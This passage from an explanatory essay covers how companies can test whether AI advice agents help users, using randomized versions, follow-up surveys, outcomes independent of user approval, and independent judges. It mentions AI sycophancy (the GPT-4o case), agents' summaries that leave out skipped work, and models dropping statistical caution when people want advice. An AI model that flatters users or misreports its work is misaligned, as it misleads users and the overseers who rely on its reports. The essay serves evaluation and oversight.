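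The best models may be outgrowing this weakness. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right causes every time, and it ran controlled experiments without being told to. Three other models ran them only after receiving a written five-step procedure, and got 87%, 73% and 40% of the systems right. But all of these agents could run any experiments their budgets allowed. An agent that advises people usually can't, however skilled it is, and its skill can't replace the missing experiments.

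A harmful agent and a helpful one can have identical records. For example, 60 of Agent A's 100 users might do well when 70 would have done well without it, while 60 of Agent B's 100 users do well when only 50 would have without it. Any method that uses only these records must lead to the same conclusion about both agents, however skilled the analyst, so it will be wrong about at least one of them unless it leads to no conclusion.

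So an agent that knows statistics should decline to say whether it helps, which is an advantage over a confident practitioner. But Okumura's results suggest that models tend to drop this caution when somebody wants advice. Published figures on how people fare without help could fill some of the gap, but the prison-visit trials showed that these rates differ enormously between groups that sound alike. An agent that has learned about regression to the mean can also use it to excuse a user's decline after an unusually good first week, and sometimes that explanation will be correct.

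### What would help

A company can assign users at random to different versions of its agent, or it can have one agent choose at random between two reasonable ways of replying. In the example of the quarrelling friends, the random choice would stop the agent from confronting only people who already seemed ready for it. But if both ways of replying leave people worse off than having no chatbot, the company will learn only which one does less harm.

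The company then has to find out what happened after the conversation. It could ask users a month later, with their permission, whether they sent the message the agent drafted and whether they regretted it. Many people won't reply, but random assignment makes the missing replies easier to interpret. If 30% reply in both groups, the comparison is probably fair, though different kinds of people may have replied in each. If 30% reply in one group and 20% in the other, one version may be driving people away, and the company should investigate that before trusting the answers.

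At least one of the outcomes measured should not depend on users' approval. For a tutor, that could be a test taken without the chatbot, which revealed the harm to the Turkish pupils. For an agent that gives personal advice, it might be whether users still speak to the friend they asked about, or how often they see other people. OpenAI could have counted sycophantic replies in its A/B test, which would probably have caught the GPT-4o problem. It has since added sycophancy checks to its release process.

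A different model or a person should judge the agent's work. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that even moving the same text into a new conversation makes the judgment stricter. The judge should also see the full log, because an agent's summary can fail to mention that it skipped some of the work. A second model costs little to run but may share the agent's biases, since most of the nine models in Mai and colleagues' study saw connections in the ambiguous stories. People are slower and can read only a small sample, but they may notice a problem that nobody thought to measure, as the GPT-4o testers partly did. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over such doubts, even when the A/B test looks good.
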